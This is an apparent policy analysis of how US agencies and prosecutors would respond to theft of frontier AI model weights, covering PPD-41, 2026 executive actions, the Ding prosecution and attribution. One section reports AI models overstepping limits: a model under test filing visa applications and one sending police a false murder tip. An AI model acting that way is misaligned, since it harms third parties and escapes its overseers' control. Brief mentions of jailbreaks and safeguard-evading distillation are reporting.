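By day 50 of the example, the developer might have removed the intruders from its network and changed its passwords, but the foreign intelligence service would be using the stolen model every day. Someone would have to decide whether to try to destroy the copy, publicly accuse the foreign government, tighten controls on the chips it needs, or impose sanctions. These powers are spread across the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies, and the State, Commerce and Treasury departments.

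A broad reading of PPD-41 would also put the FBI in charge of countering the threat from the stolen model. Threat response, which the FBI leads, includes "developing and executing courses of action to mitigate the immediate threat", and a stolen model in hostile hands is arguably such a threat. But the FBI could not order the Commerce Department to restrict an export or the military to attack a foreign server, because PPD-41 does not change any agency's legal powers. At most, the FBI could propose a plan and ask the other agencies to carry out their parts.

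In practice, the Cyber Response Group would make recommendations to the Deputies Committee, where the second-ranking officials of the main departments meet. Disagreements could go on to the cabinet-level committee and then to the president. Commerce, State and Treasury all belong to the Cyber Response Group, so the right departments would at least take part in the discussions.

This arrangement is defensible because breaking into another state's computers to delete a file could start a wider conflict, and that decision belongs to the president whatever a response plan provides. However, PPD-41 does not make any official responsible for preparing these options before a theft, or for tracking the stolen copy after the coordination group has dissolved.

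It is also unclear who would chair the committee. The annex gives the chair to the White House cybersecurity coordinator "or an equivalent successor". According to Horizon, the National Security Council's cyber staff was not central to drafting Trump's June 2026 order on AI, and the Office of the National Cyber Director, a separate White House office with a few dozen staff, reportedly did much of that work. Either could plausibly claim the chair, and the question would be better settled before a theft.

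### What the two texts of June 2026 changed

Trump signed two documents on AI security within four days. Neither document's public version names an agency to lead the response when someone steals model weights from a private company.

Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), came first, on June 2. Its stated policy includes protecting American intellectual property from theft by adversaries, but its instructions deal mostly with the damage that capable models could do to other people's computers. The Treasury leads a clearinghouse for software flaws, and CISA must speed up the defence of civilian federal systems. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA together design a voluntary scheme in which developers can give the government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

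The NSA's director uses a classified set of tests to decide which models are good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". If a stolen model had already gone through the tests, officials would know on the first day roughly what the thief could do with it, and could more easily argue that the incident was significant. If the developer had stayed out of the scheme, officials might have to start from the developer's public claims about the model.

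The order also directs the Attorney General to prioritize cases in which people use AI to break into computers. That priority would not cover a spy who stole a model with conventional hacking tools, although ordinary criminal law would still apply.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) pointed out that the order relies on existing budgets and leaves unclear which organisations should do some of the technical work. It also warned that federal systems could become a target for thieves if they hold sensitive details about models.

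The second text, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), deals more directly with theft. Dated June 5, it replaced NSM-25, President Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI and national security. It gave the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA (through its AI Security Center) 120 days, until October 3, to develop partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" to help secure the most advanced American AI. The partnerships may include sharing threat intelligence, staging mock attacks, helping companies vet staff and strengthening data centre security.

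These measures are preventive, but they could also speed up a response. If NSA staff had tested a developer's defences in August, they would already know its network and security team if it called for help in December. This would apply only to companies willing to take part.

NSPM-11 also defines "AI incident response" to include detecting, analysing and recovering from "data loss or spillage of AI systems", whether by accident or through an attack. The theft of a model's weights fits that description well. But the public text never uses the term again, so the definition does not make anyone responsible for responding.

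The explanation may be in a classified annex, which was due within 90 days of the memorandum, by September 3. The annex could well assign responsibility for stolen weights to a particular agency. If so, the officials concerned would know what to do, and the gap would be smaller than it looks from outside the government. Developers would benefit only if the government had told them about the assignment, which it could do through staff with security clearances.

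NSPM-11 lists the FBI's director among its recipients but gives the FBI no task by name, and the Commerce Department is not on the list. Horizon observed that neither of the two texts gives a task to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce office that runs export controls. But on June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order, BIS directed Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), an analysis by the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute that is critical of the administration. Written roles therefore seem to be a poor guide to which agency will act first.

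For the theft in the example, the public texts give this division of work:

| What someone has to do | Who leads | Where the role comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Find out who broke in and look for other victims | FBI | PPD-41 |
| Help the developer and warn others with the same weakness | CISA | PPD-41 |
| Combine the intelligence agencies' information | Director of National Intelligence | PPD-41 |
| Judge how dangerous the model's hacking skills are | NSA's director, if the developer took part in testing | Executive Order 14409 |
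| Help secure the developer's next model | NSA, the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the Director of National Intelligence, if the company is willing | NSPM-11 |
| Decide what to do about the copy abroad | No named lead; White House committees and the president | PPD-41, by default |

### The Super Intelligence Force

On October 4, 2026, Trump announced a task force to coordinate federal policy on AI, which he prefers to call "super intelligence". Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads this Super Intelligence Force. *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), an Associated Press report in Fortune, also lists Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson, Pentagon chief technology officer Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, who heads the federal personnel office. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence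 Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) adds Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

Clayton's appointment brings one of the three PPD-41 leads closer to the president. After a theft of weights, he would be responsible for intelligence support under that 2016 directive and would also chair the president's task force on AI, making him the closest thing to an overall lead. But he would not command the FBI's investigation, and neither the FBI nor CISA appears in the lists of members above.

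The force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and to determine the federal government's responsibility, according to Wall Street Journal reporting quoted in Political Wire's *New AI Czar Unveils Goals* (2026). Gold (2026) reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that the force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on October 15. If the 120 days began that day, as Stan (2026) writes in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, they end on February 12, 2027.

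#### What it told developers to report

The force made its first demand before it had a charter. On October 8 Anthropic told the State Department that a model it was testing had submitted 20 visa applications through a public form. Philadelphia police also said that an Anthropic model had sent them a false tip about a murder. On October 9 the force's leaders said that AI companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair the harm, and that this was "not optional". Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) published the full statement in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* and noted that it left enforcement and penalties unclear.

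Whether the demand covers stolen weights is debatable. In ordinary usage, the theft of a model is an incident involving that model. But the leaders were reacting to models that had misbehaved, and *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) describes the demand as one to report "rogue behavior". A developer's lawyer could argue that the theft of a model is not rogue behavior by the model. The statement refers to an agreement between Trump and the leading AI companies, but that agreement is voluntary, so the demand does not by itself create the legal duty that federal law lacks.

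A developer would still be unwise to ignore the demand. The officials who made it have influence with the president, and one of them helps run the Pentagon, a large potential customer. After a theft, the developer would find it awkward to tell them it had thought the demand covered only rogue models.

A system that Michael is to build may settle which agency would be in charge. According to Stan, it should give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks for getting past a model's safeguards). A foreign intelligence service copying the weights would be a breach. The system would also give developers one more office to call, in a department that PPD-41 does not put in charge of break-ins at private companies. A developer's report would be of little use unless Michael's staff quickly passed it to the FBI and CISA.

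#### What it has done since

At its October meeting, the force commissioned the president's science advisers to write a report on AI risk. One of the report's three subjects is "model control and accountability", which might include stolen models. The force did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting.

In November, the Trump AI task force discussed getting critical industries to report cyberattacks that use AI (Constantin, 2026, *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting*). Such reports might reveal that a stolen model was being used, but only if someone could tell which model the attackers had used.

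By early December the task force had apparently not announced who would lead the response to a theft, and it still had about ten weeks to do so. On December 3 its chairs and company leaders set deadlines for four central goals of their accord. The companies are to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month, according to Semafor reporting quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), and good auditors might find weak points in how a company guards its weights.

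### What the Hugging Face breach showed

The best real test of these arrangements was the OpenAI model's break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. Although no foreign spy was involved, Hugging Face did not know for several days who the intruder was, which is the situation PPD-41 is meant for.

Under the directive, the FBI should have led the investigation and CISA should have offered Hugging Face help. Very little of this was publicly visible. Combs (2026) reported in *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?*, published on July 23, that the FBI declined to comment and that others called for more transparency. No agency seems to have announced a coordination group or published findings, so the public relied mainly on the companies' accounts.

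The FBI routinely declines to discuss its investigations, so its silence about the Hugging Face breach is only weak evidence that it did nothing. Agents may have been at the company within hours. But because outsiders could not see the response, the breach does not show them that the arrangements work for AI companies.

The political response involved other parts of the government. Senator Banks wrote to the Treasury Secretary about the episode in August. His letter concerned oversight of unreleased models rather than the investigation, but his choice of recipient fits Horizon's observation that the Treasury, which had little to do with AI policy before 2026, had become one of the most active departments in that area. In October, the Super Intelligence Force gave the government's public response to Anthropic's visa applications within about a day.

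A theft of weights would probably go the same way, with the FBI investigating quietly and the White House making the public statements. That could work well if the White House coordinated with investigators first, but an early statement could prompt the intruder to destroy evidence. PPD-41 already makes the Cyber Response Group responsible for the communications strategy in significant incidents. Clayton's group would need to leave that job to the Cyber Response Group or openly take it over.

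### Could CISA do its part?

CISA has lost about a third of its staff, but Executive Order 14409 gave it more to do. The Brennan Center wrote in June 2026 that the administration had also forced out nearly all of the agency's senior career officials and proposed cutting its budget by another $700 million. CISA had not had a Senate-confirmed director since Trump returned to office and was on its third acting director, by Horizon's count.

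The losses might not hurt the developer in the example very much, because a leading AI company can afford its own security engineers and an outside firm such as Mandiant, and would probably manage to remove the intruder without federal help. But if the intruder came in through a small supplier that lacked those resources, CISA could be the only experienced help available to the supplier.

The greater loss would be in CISA's work with companies other than the victim. CISA has to work out which of them use the same flawed software, reach the right person at each one and persuade that person to act the same day. This takes staff who know the industry and whom companies already trust, and new recruits can't replace them quickly.

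The NSA could take over some of this work through its new partnerships, since it has deep technical expertise and has largely escaped steep cuts. But it could most easily reach the companies that had chosen to work with it, and the intruder might next target a company outside those partnerships.

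## What could the FBI and federal prosecutors do?

If the thief were still in the United States, the FBI could quickly search the thief's home, seize devices and make an arrest, possibly before the weights went any further. Prosecutors could also charge the foreign intelligence officers in the example, but they would probably never get them into a courtroom.

### Arresting thieves and watching spies

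The FBI would lead the investigation under PPD-41. It is both a police force and the main domestic counterintelligence service. Its agents collect evidence that prosecutors can put before a jury. They also try to learn what a foreign spy service is doing and obstruct it, and their best counterintelligence operations may never become public.

In a criminal case, FBI agents can get a search warrant by showing a judge probable cause to believe the search will find evidence of a crime. In a counterintelligence case, under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, they can ask a special court to secretly approve surveillance of a suspected foreign agent. They can also try to turn a spy into a double agent or, with the developer's help, let a known spy steal a deliberately damaged model.

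The two jobs conflict because an arrest reveals what the FBI knows. A foreign intelligence service that reads the charges may learn which of its servers the FBI has found, and will then abandon them. If the first clue came from a source inside the foreign government, a trial could put that person in danger. The Classified Information Procedures Act of 1980 lets a judge approve a summary in place of a classified document. But if the judge decides a summary would be unfair to the defendant, prosecutors may have to choose between revealing the secret and dropping the charge.

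Waiting can be worse, because the thief can copy the weights again at any time. If an employee has taken them home on a drive, every day agents spend watching gives the employee another chance to upload the files or hand over the drive, so the FBI should act as soon as a judge signs a warrant.

In the example, the weights have been abroad for three weeks by the time anyone notices. An early arrest would not bring them back, but watching the intruders for a few weeks might show where the weights went and whether the intruders are also inside another developer's network. Watching would make more sense than an early arrest in this case, provided the developer had disconnected the machines that held its next model.

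Prosecutors can ease the conflict by charging someone in secret. A judge can seal the indictment so that the suspect doesn't know that traveling could lead to arrest.

### What prosecutors would have to prove

Federal prosecutors could charge the theft of a model's weights as any of three crimes. The penalties below are the maximums for one person on one count, and actual sentences are usually much shorter.

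| Crime | What prosecutors must prove | Maximum penalty | Where a case could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic espionage (18 U.S.C. 1831) | The defendant knowingly took, copied or received a trade secret, intending or knowing that this would benefit a foreign government, or a body or agent it controls | 15 years; a fine of $5 million or twice the gain or loss | Showing the link to the government at the time of the theft |
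| Theft of trade secrets (18 U.S.C. 1832) | The defendant knowingly did the same, intending to give someone other than the owner an economic benefit and intending or knowing that it would injure the owner | 10 years; a fine of $250,000 or twice the gain or loss | Showing an economic benefit if the thief wanted the model only for spying |
| Computer intrusion (18 U.S.C. 1030) | The defendant intentionally entered a computer without authorisation, or went beyond authorised access, and obtained information | 5 years for a first offence if the information is worth over $5,000 | Charging an insider whose login allowed access to the files |

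For either trade secret crime, prosecutors must show that the weights were a trade secret. Federal law defines this as information that its owner has taken "reasonable measures" to keep secret and that has economic value because others don't have it. The weights of a leading closed model clearly have such value, but those of an open-weight model would not qualify because anyone can download them.

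"Reasonable" is a much lower standard than RAND's SL5. Prosecutors pointed to fairly ordinary precautions in the case of Linwei Ding, the former Google engineer whom a jury convicted in January 2026. The Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) lists guards, cameras, two-factor login, file-transfer logs, confidentiality agreements and staff training, and notes that only employees who needed the secrets for their work could see them. Most leading developers could probably present a similar list. If a developer let researchers keep weights on their laptops, the defence could argue that its precautions were not reasonable.

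For economic espionage, prosecutors don't have to show that a foreign government ordered the theft. The judge in Ding's case, Vince Chhabria, rejected the argument that they must before the trial. The Second Circuit (2024), a federal appeals court, upheld Xiaoqing Zheng's conviction for conspiring to commit economic espionage. Midpage's *United States v. Zheng*, a summary of the ruling, explains that an intent to benefit the government is enough. Intent should be easy to show for a serving intelligence officer, but it is harder to show for an employee who takes files home and starts talking to foreign officials six months later.

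The intrusion law avoids these problems because it covers information of any kind, secret or not, but it is weaker against insiders. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people do not exceed their authorised access merely by misusing information they are allowed to obtain. An engineer who steals weights they handle as part of their job might therefore commit trade secret theft but not computer intrusion.

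A company that accepted the weights could also be guilty. The U.S. Code's *Economic espionage* (2021) covers anyone who knowingly receives or buys a stolen trade secret to benefit a foreign government, and the ordinary theft law has a similar clause. An organisation can be fined up to three times the secret's value to it, including the research costs it avoided. If the model would have cost $300 million to develop, the fine could reach $900 million, though an American court would struggle to collect it from a company with no assets in the country.

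According to *Extraterritoriality*, a page from an archived Department of Justice manual for prosecutors, both trade secret crimes apply abroad if the offender is an American citizen, permanent resident or organisation, or if someone committed an act "in furtherance of the offense" in the United States. The intruders in the example copied files from American machines, which should meet the second condition.

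The case would be harder if a foreign hacker copied the weights from a data centre in Europe without touching anything in America. The trade secret laws might not apply, even though the developer was American. Prosecutors could instead use the intrusion law, which covers foreign computers whose use affects American commerce.

### What happened when an insider stole from Google

Ding took documents about the chips, networking equipment and software that Google uses to train and run large models, not a model's weights. His case is still the best public guide to how an American prosecution for stealing AI technology goes, because court papers give dates for almost every step.

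Google hired Ding in 2019 to work on software for its data centres. According to the superseding indictment, he moved files out from May 21, 2022 until May 2, 2023. He copied the contents of confidential files into the Notes app on his company laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal Google Cloud account. This method helped him evade immediate detection by the system Google used to monitor data leaving its network. The account eventually held more than 1,000 files.

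Less than a month after the first upload, the head of a young Chinese company emailed Ding about a job as chief technology officer, at about $14,800 a month. Ding spent the following winter in China and helped the company raise money. By May 2023 he had founded his own Chinese company, Zhisuan, which proposed to build software for training large models. He did not tell Google about his involvement with either company.

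Google first noticed Ding's uploads on a later trip, when he uploaded more files from China to a second personal account on December 2, 2023. When a Google investigator asked about them on December 8, he said he wanted evidence of his work, and he signed a statement that he had deleted everything. He did not mention the earlier files.

Three weeks later, on December 29, Google learned that Ding had presented himself to investors in Beijing as Zhisuan's chief executive. It then cut off his access, searched his network history and found the uploads from 2022 and 2023. Security footage also showed a colleague scanning Ding's badge at the office on three days when he was in China.

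By then Ding had resigned and booked a one-way flight to Beijing for January 7, 2024. He had also downloaded the stolen files to his own computer less than two weeks before resigning, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, so he did this after signing the statement. The FBI searched his home the day before the flight and his online accounts a week later.

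The FBI did well to search Ding's house eight days after Google found the main theft, but by then 19 months had passed since the first upload. Google's worst mistake was probably taking Ding's word on December 8 instead of searching his network history, which could have revealed the earlier uploads. Questioning him also alerted him that he was under suspicion. A developer that suspects an employee of taking weights should check its logs and call the FBI before it talks to the employee.

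#### From 14 convictions to less than a year in prison

Prosecutors charged Ding with four counts of trade secret theft in March 2024, about two months after the search. In February 2025 they expanded the charges to seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage. The jury at his January 2026 trial convicted him on all 14 counts after three hours of deliberation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). An FBI official called it the first conviction for AI-related economic espionage.

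On August 20, less than seven months after the verdict, Chhabria acquitted Ding on all seven espionage counts but left the seven theft convictions in place. He found a lack of evidence that Ding had intended or known that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

Prosecutors had evidence that Ding wanted to work with bodies the Chinese government controlled, but it dated from autumn 2023, and the theft they had described to the jury had ended that spring. At a hearing before the ruling, Chhabria called it a "real stretch" to infer Ding's earlier intent from his later conduct, Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case* reported. Prosecutors might have avoided this problem by basing the espionage charges on the December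 download, but Chhabria did not think they had presented it as a theft at trial.

On September 1 Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. Ding must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution. Reports differ on the size of his fine. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) gives $2,500, while *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (Business Today, 2026) gives $25,000. By October Ding was appealing his conviction, and the State Department had imposed sanctions on his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

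Other engineers have received longer terms. Anthony Levandowski got 18 months for taking secrets from Google's self-driving car project (Department of Justice, *Former Uber Executive Sentenced To 18 Months In Jail*). Chenguang Gong got 46 months for stealing missile-detection technology (Department of Justice, *Bay Area Man Sentenced to Nearly 4 Years in Prison*).

Ding's lawyers asked for three months of home confinement, arguing that Google had suffered no actual loss, according to MLex's *Ex-Google engineer seeks home confinement in trade secrets case* (2026). A defendant accused of stealing weights could make the same argument, since copying leaves the developer's own weights intact. Prosecutors would have to estimate the harm another way, perhaps from the training costs that the thief avoided.

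A thief who delivered a frontier model to a foreign army could still expect a much longer sentence than Ding's, because prosecutors offered no evidence that Ding had passed the secrets to anyone, according to The Wire China. The FBI may therefore have seized the files before the theft did much damage. If Ding had sent two terabytes of weights to Beijing on the day he took them, the same search would have produced good evidence for a trial, but Beijing would still have had a copy.

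The search also came one day before Ding was due to fly to China, which has no extradition treaty with the United States. If he had changed his ticket to January 5, prosecutors might have had a strong case but been unable to bring him to trial.

### Thieves who stay abroad

American prosecutors have charged foreign state hackers many times. Three of the best-known indictments name 21 people, none of whom is known to have stood trial in the United States.

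| Date of charges | Defendants | What prosecutors alleged | Known to have stood trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2014 | 5 Chinese army officers | Hacking US Steel, Westinghouse and other American organisations | 0 |
| July 2018 | 12 Russian military intelligence officers | Hacking Democratic Party organisations during the 2016 election | 0 |
| February 2020 | 4 Chinese army officers | Stealing data on about 145 million Americans from the credit agency Equifax | 0 |

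The Equifax case most closely resembles a theft of weights. The hackers copied a large and valuable data set from a private company, and prosecutors charged them with economic espionage because the company's data compilations and database designs were trade secrets. The indictment came about two and a half years after the breach. At that rate, the intelligence officers in the example would face charges in mid-2029, when the stolen model would be badly out of date.

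An indictment can be useful even without a trial. It makes travel risky for the people it names, shows other companies which methods to look for, and gives the government a public basis for sanctions. But naming suspects too early would end any surveillance of them.

Foreign intelligence officers sometimes travel to countries where they can be arrested. Yanjun Xu, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security, tried to obtain jet engine technology by cultivating an engineer at GE Aviation. The company worked with the FBI, which used the engineer's continuing contact with Xu to lure Xu to Belgium, where police arrested him in April 2018. A jury in Ohio convicted him in 2021, and a judge sentenced him to 20 years. Xu returned to China in a prisoner exchange in November 2024. The operation worked because the FBI found out early, the company cooperated, and Xu needed to meet someone in person,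 which a hacker who already has the weights would not need to do.

Prosecuting a foreign company is difficult too. In July 2026 the Justice Department dropped a 15-year-old case against Pangang Group, a Chinese state-owned steelmaker accused of conspiring to obtain DuPont's process for making a white pigment. It also gave up the right to bring the charges again. In a related case, a court had sentenced Walter Liew, a California businessman, to 15 years in prison in 2014. *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case*, a note by the law firm Sidley, says criminal court is often "the hardest and most resource intensive place to obtain a result". Prosecuting a Chinese AI company that received stolen weights from its government would probably be similarly difficult.

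Criminal law therefore works much better against insiders than against foreign hackers. Courts can also authorise agents to seize property or delete files from some machines, which could matter more to the developer than a conviction.

### Before a theft

An FBI agent who already knows the developer's security chief will probably get useful information sooner than one who has to find out whom to call. The FBI's field offices have staff who deal with private companies, and the bureau shares warnings with businesses through InfraGard, a membership network it runs. Agents also brief companies and their employees on how foreign spies recruit people. A developer near San Francisco could ask the local office for one named contact for cyber and another for counterintelligence, since it may not know at first whether an outsider or an employee took the weights.

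How much of this happens at each AI developer is not public. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion piece apparently from 2025, implied that the existing help fell short. It called for faster warnings to AI companies, including classified briefings like those that other critical industries receive, and for regularly updated guidance from the FBI, the NSA and CISA on protecting unreleased models.

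The FBI can give companies only limited help with vetting staff. The partnerships under NSPM-11 may include such help, but Horizon places that work in the NSA, not the FBI. A private employer generally can't order an FBI criminal record check unless a law provides for one. The FBI can warn a company about a particular employee, but it may not do so if the warning would expose a source or an investigation.

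Vetting at the time of hiring would not have caught Ding, because his thefts began three years after he joined Google. Checks during his employment would have had a better chance of catching him. Comparing his badge records with his travel, or searching for his name among the founders of Chinese companies, could have raised questions months earlier. Google could do much of this checking without the FBI.

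#### Does the FBI have the people?

The FBI has roughly 13,000 special agents, but it doesn't publish how many work on Chinese espionage or on protecting AI companies. According to figures Senator Mark Warner released in October 2025, nearly a quarter of all agents were assigned to immigration enforcement. Those figures are more than a year old, so some of those agents may have returned to their old work.

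The theft of a frontier model would be so serious that the FBI director would surely find agents to investigate it. A shortage of agents would do more harm earlier, when someone has to follow up a vague tip about an engineer's second job or a strange server. Such tips are easy to put off, and Ding's case shows how damaging even one more week's delay could have been.

#### Do the companies trust it?

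Companies do work with the FBI. Google cooperated in Ding's case, and the head of the FBI's San Francisco office publicly praised the partnership after the verdict. In November 2025 Anthropic said it had coordinated with the authorities after finding a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude to attack about 30 organisations. However, companies have more reason to publicise this kind of cooperation than to disclose incidents they decided not to report.

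Executives who already fear new government orders after a theft may also be wary of a prosecution, because the company could have to explain its security in open court. Judges can protect the secrets themselves, however.

An FBI investigation could also affect the developer's staff. From 2018 to 2022 the Justice Department ran the China Initiative, a programme against economic espionage that ended after several cases against academics collapsed and critics accused it of encouraging suspicion of people of Chinese descent. AI developers employ many Chinese-born researchers, and an executive might fear losing some of them if agents asked about everyone with family in China. The FBI could reduce that fear by starting with access logs and unexplained file transfers, which are better evidence than nationality.

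OpenAI's experience in 2023 shows how a company can misjudge when to call the FBI. Toner (2026) recounted in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* that an intruder got into the company's internal communication channels and took information about how it develops its technology. The New York Times reported in 2024 that OpenAI had not told the FBI because its executives believed the intruder was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. They may have been right, but they could not check that belief against the FBI's other cases.

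## How could the government establish who took the weights and who is running them?

The developer in the example can probably work out how the intruder got in and when the two terabytes left its network, but its logs are much less likely to show who the intruder was. Judging who was responsible is called attribution, and American agencies have often named a foreign government within weeks or months of discovering an intrusion.

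Finding out who is running the stolen model is a separate problem. Technical tests can identify a copy that the thief publishes or sells access to, but not one that an intelligence service keeps to itself.

### How investigators identify an intruder

Suppose the logs show that the weights went to a rented server in the Netherlands. Its IP address identifies the server but not the person who rented it. The FBI can ask the Dutch police to obtain the hosting company's records, which may show how the customer paid and where they logged in from. State hackers expect this, so they often rent servers under false names and connect through a chain of other people's hacked routers.

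The address becomes less useful over time. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks*, an alert published on December 5, 2026, warns that cloud companies may later reassign an attacker's address to a harmless customer. This could already have happened by day 21 of the example.

The intruder's tools may be a better clue. Hackers reuse code and servers because replacing them takes time and money, so investigators compare what they find with earlier cases. In August 2026, American authorities seized the hacking tools of QTFY, a group described in *China-Linked Hacking Group QTFY Targets Military and Critical Infrastructure* (2026) by the FBI, the NSA and the Cyber National Mission Force, a military unit. Kapko's *Officials disrupt Chinese espionage operation that hit multiple federal agencies* (2026) reports that attackers funded by the Chinese government had used the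 tools in highly sensitive networks for more than eight years without anyone noticing. Investigators who have a group's whole toolkit can look for it in older, unsolved break-ins.

But hackers can plant misleading clues. Russian military hackers who disrupted the 2018 Winter Olympics made their malware resemble North Korean code, and some analysts initially blamed North Korea. Shared tools also make it harder to identify the attacker. The FBI's December alert describes ARTEX, a framework for automating break-ins with AI, which sometimes leaves the word "artex" in file names. This trace identifies the framework, but unrelated groups could be using it.

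Technical evidence often points to a group of hackers without showing who gave them orders. To find that out, the government may need intercepted communications or a human source. The NSA might overhear foreign intelligence officers discussing the weights, or someone inside their service might tell the CIA about them. NSPM-11, President Trump's June memorandum, orders the agencies to collect intelligence on foreign AI, so some of them should already be monitoring people who would know about the theft.

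The FBI's 2026 cyber strategy says attribution is strongest when investigators combine the bureau's evidence with information from intelligence agencies, foreign partners, private companies and victims. A developer that contacts the FBI early therefore helps with attribution even if it has no idea who broke in. An odd server address in its logs could match one the NSA is already watching.

### What "high confidence" means

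American intelligence agencies usually state how confident they are in a judgement. Low confidence means the information is questionable, fragmentary or poorly corroborated. Moderate confidence means the information is plausible and comes from credible sources, but its quality or corroboration is too weak to support a firmer judgement. High confidence means the judgement rests on high-quality information, though it could still be wrong.

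In the example, analysts might have low confidence that a particular foreign service was responsible if the only clue was a server its hackers had once used. They might have moderate confidence if several unusual tools also matched ones the service had used. An intercepted conversation about the stolen files could justify high confidence if its details matched the developer's logs.

Confidence is different from probability. Under the intelligence agencies' standard for written analysis, "likely" means a chance of roughly 55% to 80%. Analysts can call something likely but have low confidence in that estimate if they have little evidence.

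Even high confidence is not proof in court, though the president could expel diplomats on the basis of a secret intercept.

### How long attribution has taken

Three well-documented intrusions give an idea of how long the developer might wait for a public answer.

| Intrusion | When someone noticed | When someone publicly named a culprit | What remained unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sony Pictures | November 24, 2014 | December 19, 2014: the FBI named North Korea's government (25 days) | Who most of the hackers were; prosecutors have charged three people |
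| SolarWinds | December 13, 2020, when the security company FireEye revealed the tampered software | January 5, 2021: agencies called it "likely Russian" (23 days); April 15: the White House named Russia's foreign intelligence service (123 days) | How the hackers first got into SolarWinds |
| Microsoft signing key | June 15, 2023 | July 11, 2023: Microsoft named a China-based group (26 days); April 2, 2024: a federal review board linked the group to the Chinese government (292 days) | How and when the hackers obtained the key |

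The FBI attributed the Sony attack quickly, partly because the attackers wanted attention. They wiped computers, published stolen emails and made threats over a film about killing North Korea's leader. The FBI cited similarities to earlier North Korean malware and overlap in the servers used, but withheld some evidence to protect its sources. Several outside experts doubted the conclusion. The New York Times later reported that the NSA had been inside North Korean networks since 2010, which would explain why officials were so sure.

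After the SolarWinds hack, the government took just over three months to move from "likely Russian in origin" to high confidence in a particular intelligence service. But the company never established how the hackers first got in, and was left with three possibilities: a flaw in another company's product, guessed passwords or a trick played on an employee.

The Microsoft case most closely resembles a theft of weights. Hackers obtained a secret key that let them forge logins and read officials' email, and Microsoft did not notice that anyone had copied the key. The State Department, a customer, spotted strange activity in its own email logs. At first, Microsoft had only moderate confidence that the group was based in China. In September 2023 it suggested that the key had leaked through a file saved after a system crash, but six months later it admitted that it had not found a crash file containing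 the key.

Copying the two terabytes of weights in the example should leave more evidence than copying a tiny signing key. But the Microsoft case shows that a rich and technically capable company can know it has lost a secret and never find out how. A developer could end up in the same position, especially if it had deleted its old traffic records before it became suspicious.

If the example followed these cases, the public might first hear who was responsible between day 44 and day 47. A firm government statement could come on day 46, as with Sony, or on day 313, as with the Microsoft key. The president would probably receive a classified judgement well before then. The government might also choose never to name the thief publicly, since doing so could reveal a source who knew where the weights were.

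### What the government has said about Chinese copying

The US government has publicly accused Chinese companies of copying American AI. Its main accusations in 2026 concerned distillation, not stolen weights, but they show how officials might word an accusation of theft.

#### The April memorandum

On April 23, Michael Kratsios, Trump's science and technology adviser, sent federal agencies a memorandum about distillation. According to PC Gamer, he wrote that the government had "information indicating" that foreign entities "principally based in China" were running deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns. In passages quoted by Asia Times, he wrote that the campaigns used tens of thousands of proxy accounts to avoid detection and tricks to get past models' safeguards. The phrase "principally based in China" gives the distillers' location but leaves open whether the Chinese government directed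 them.

Anthropic had already said that DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot AI created 24,000 fraudulent accounts and used them for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, The Next Web reported. Anthropic could count these because every request passed through its own service, but requests to a stolen copy would not pass through it.

Some coverage confused distillation with hacking. The Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) described foreign actors as "cracking into" American networks to extract models. The passages quoted elsewhere describe people misusing accounts, not breaking in and copying files. If someone later stole a model's weights, officials would need to explain clearly how the theft differed from distillation.

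The Chinese embassy called the April accusation "pure slander". In July, the administration went further and accused Moonshot of using distillation to copy Anthropic's Fable, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026).

#### The September advisory

On September 8, the NSA, CISA and FBI published the most detailed accusation so far, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies allege that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI have extracted billions of tokens from American models through millions of requests since at least late 2024.

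The advisory lists which models the companies used and what they wanted from them. Moonshot, for example, allegedly took "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi-K3 model. It also describes how the companies hid their requests behind resellers called "transfer stations", shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers, and switched automatically to another route when a provider blocked one. But the entries for DeepSeek and Moonshot do not include the account records or traffic logs that would let an outsider check the claims.

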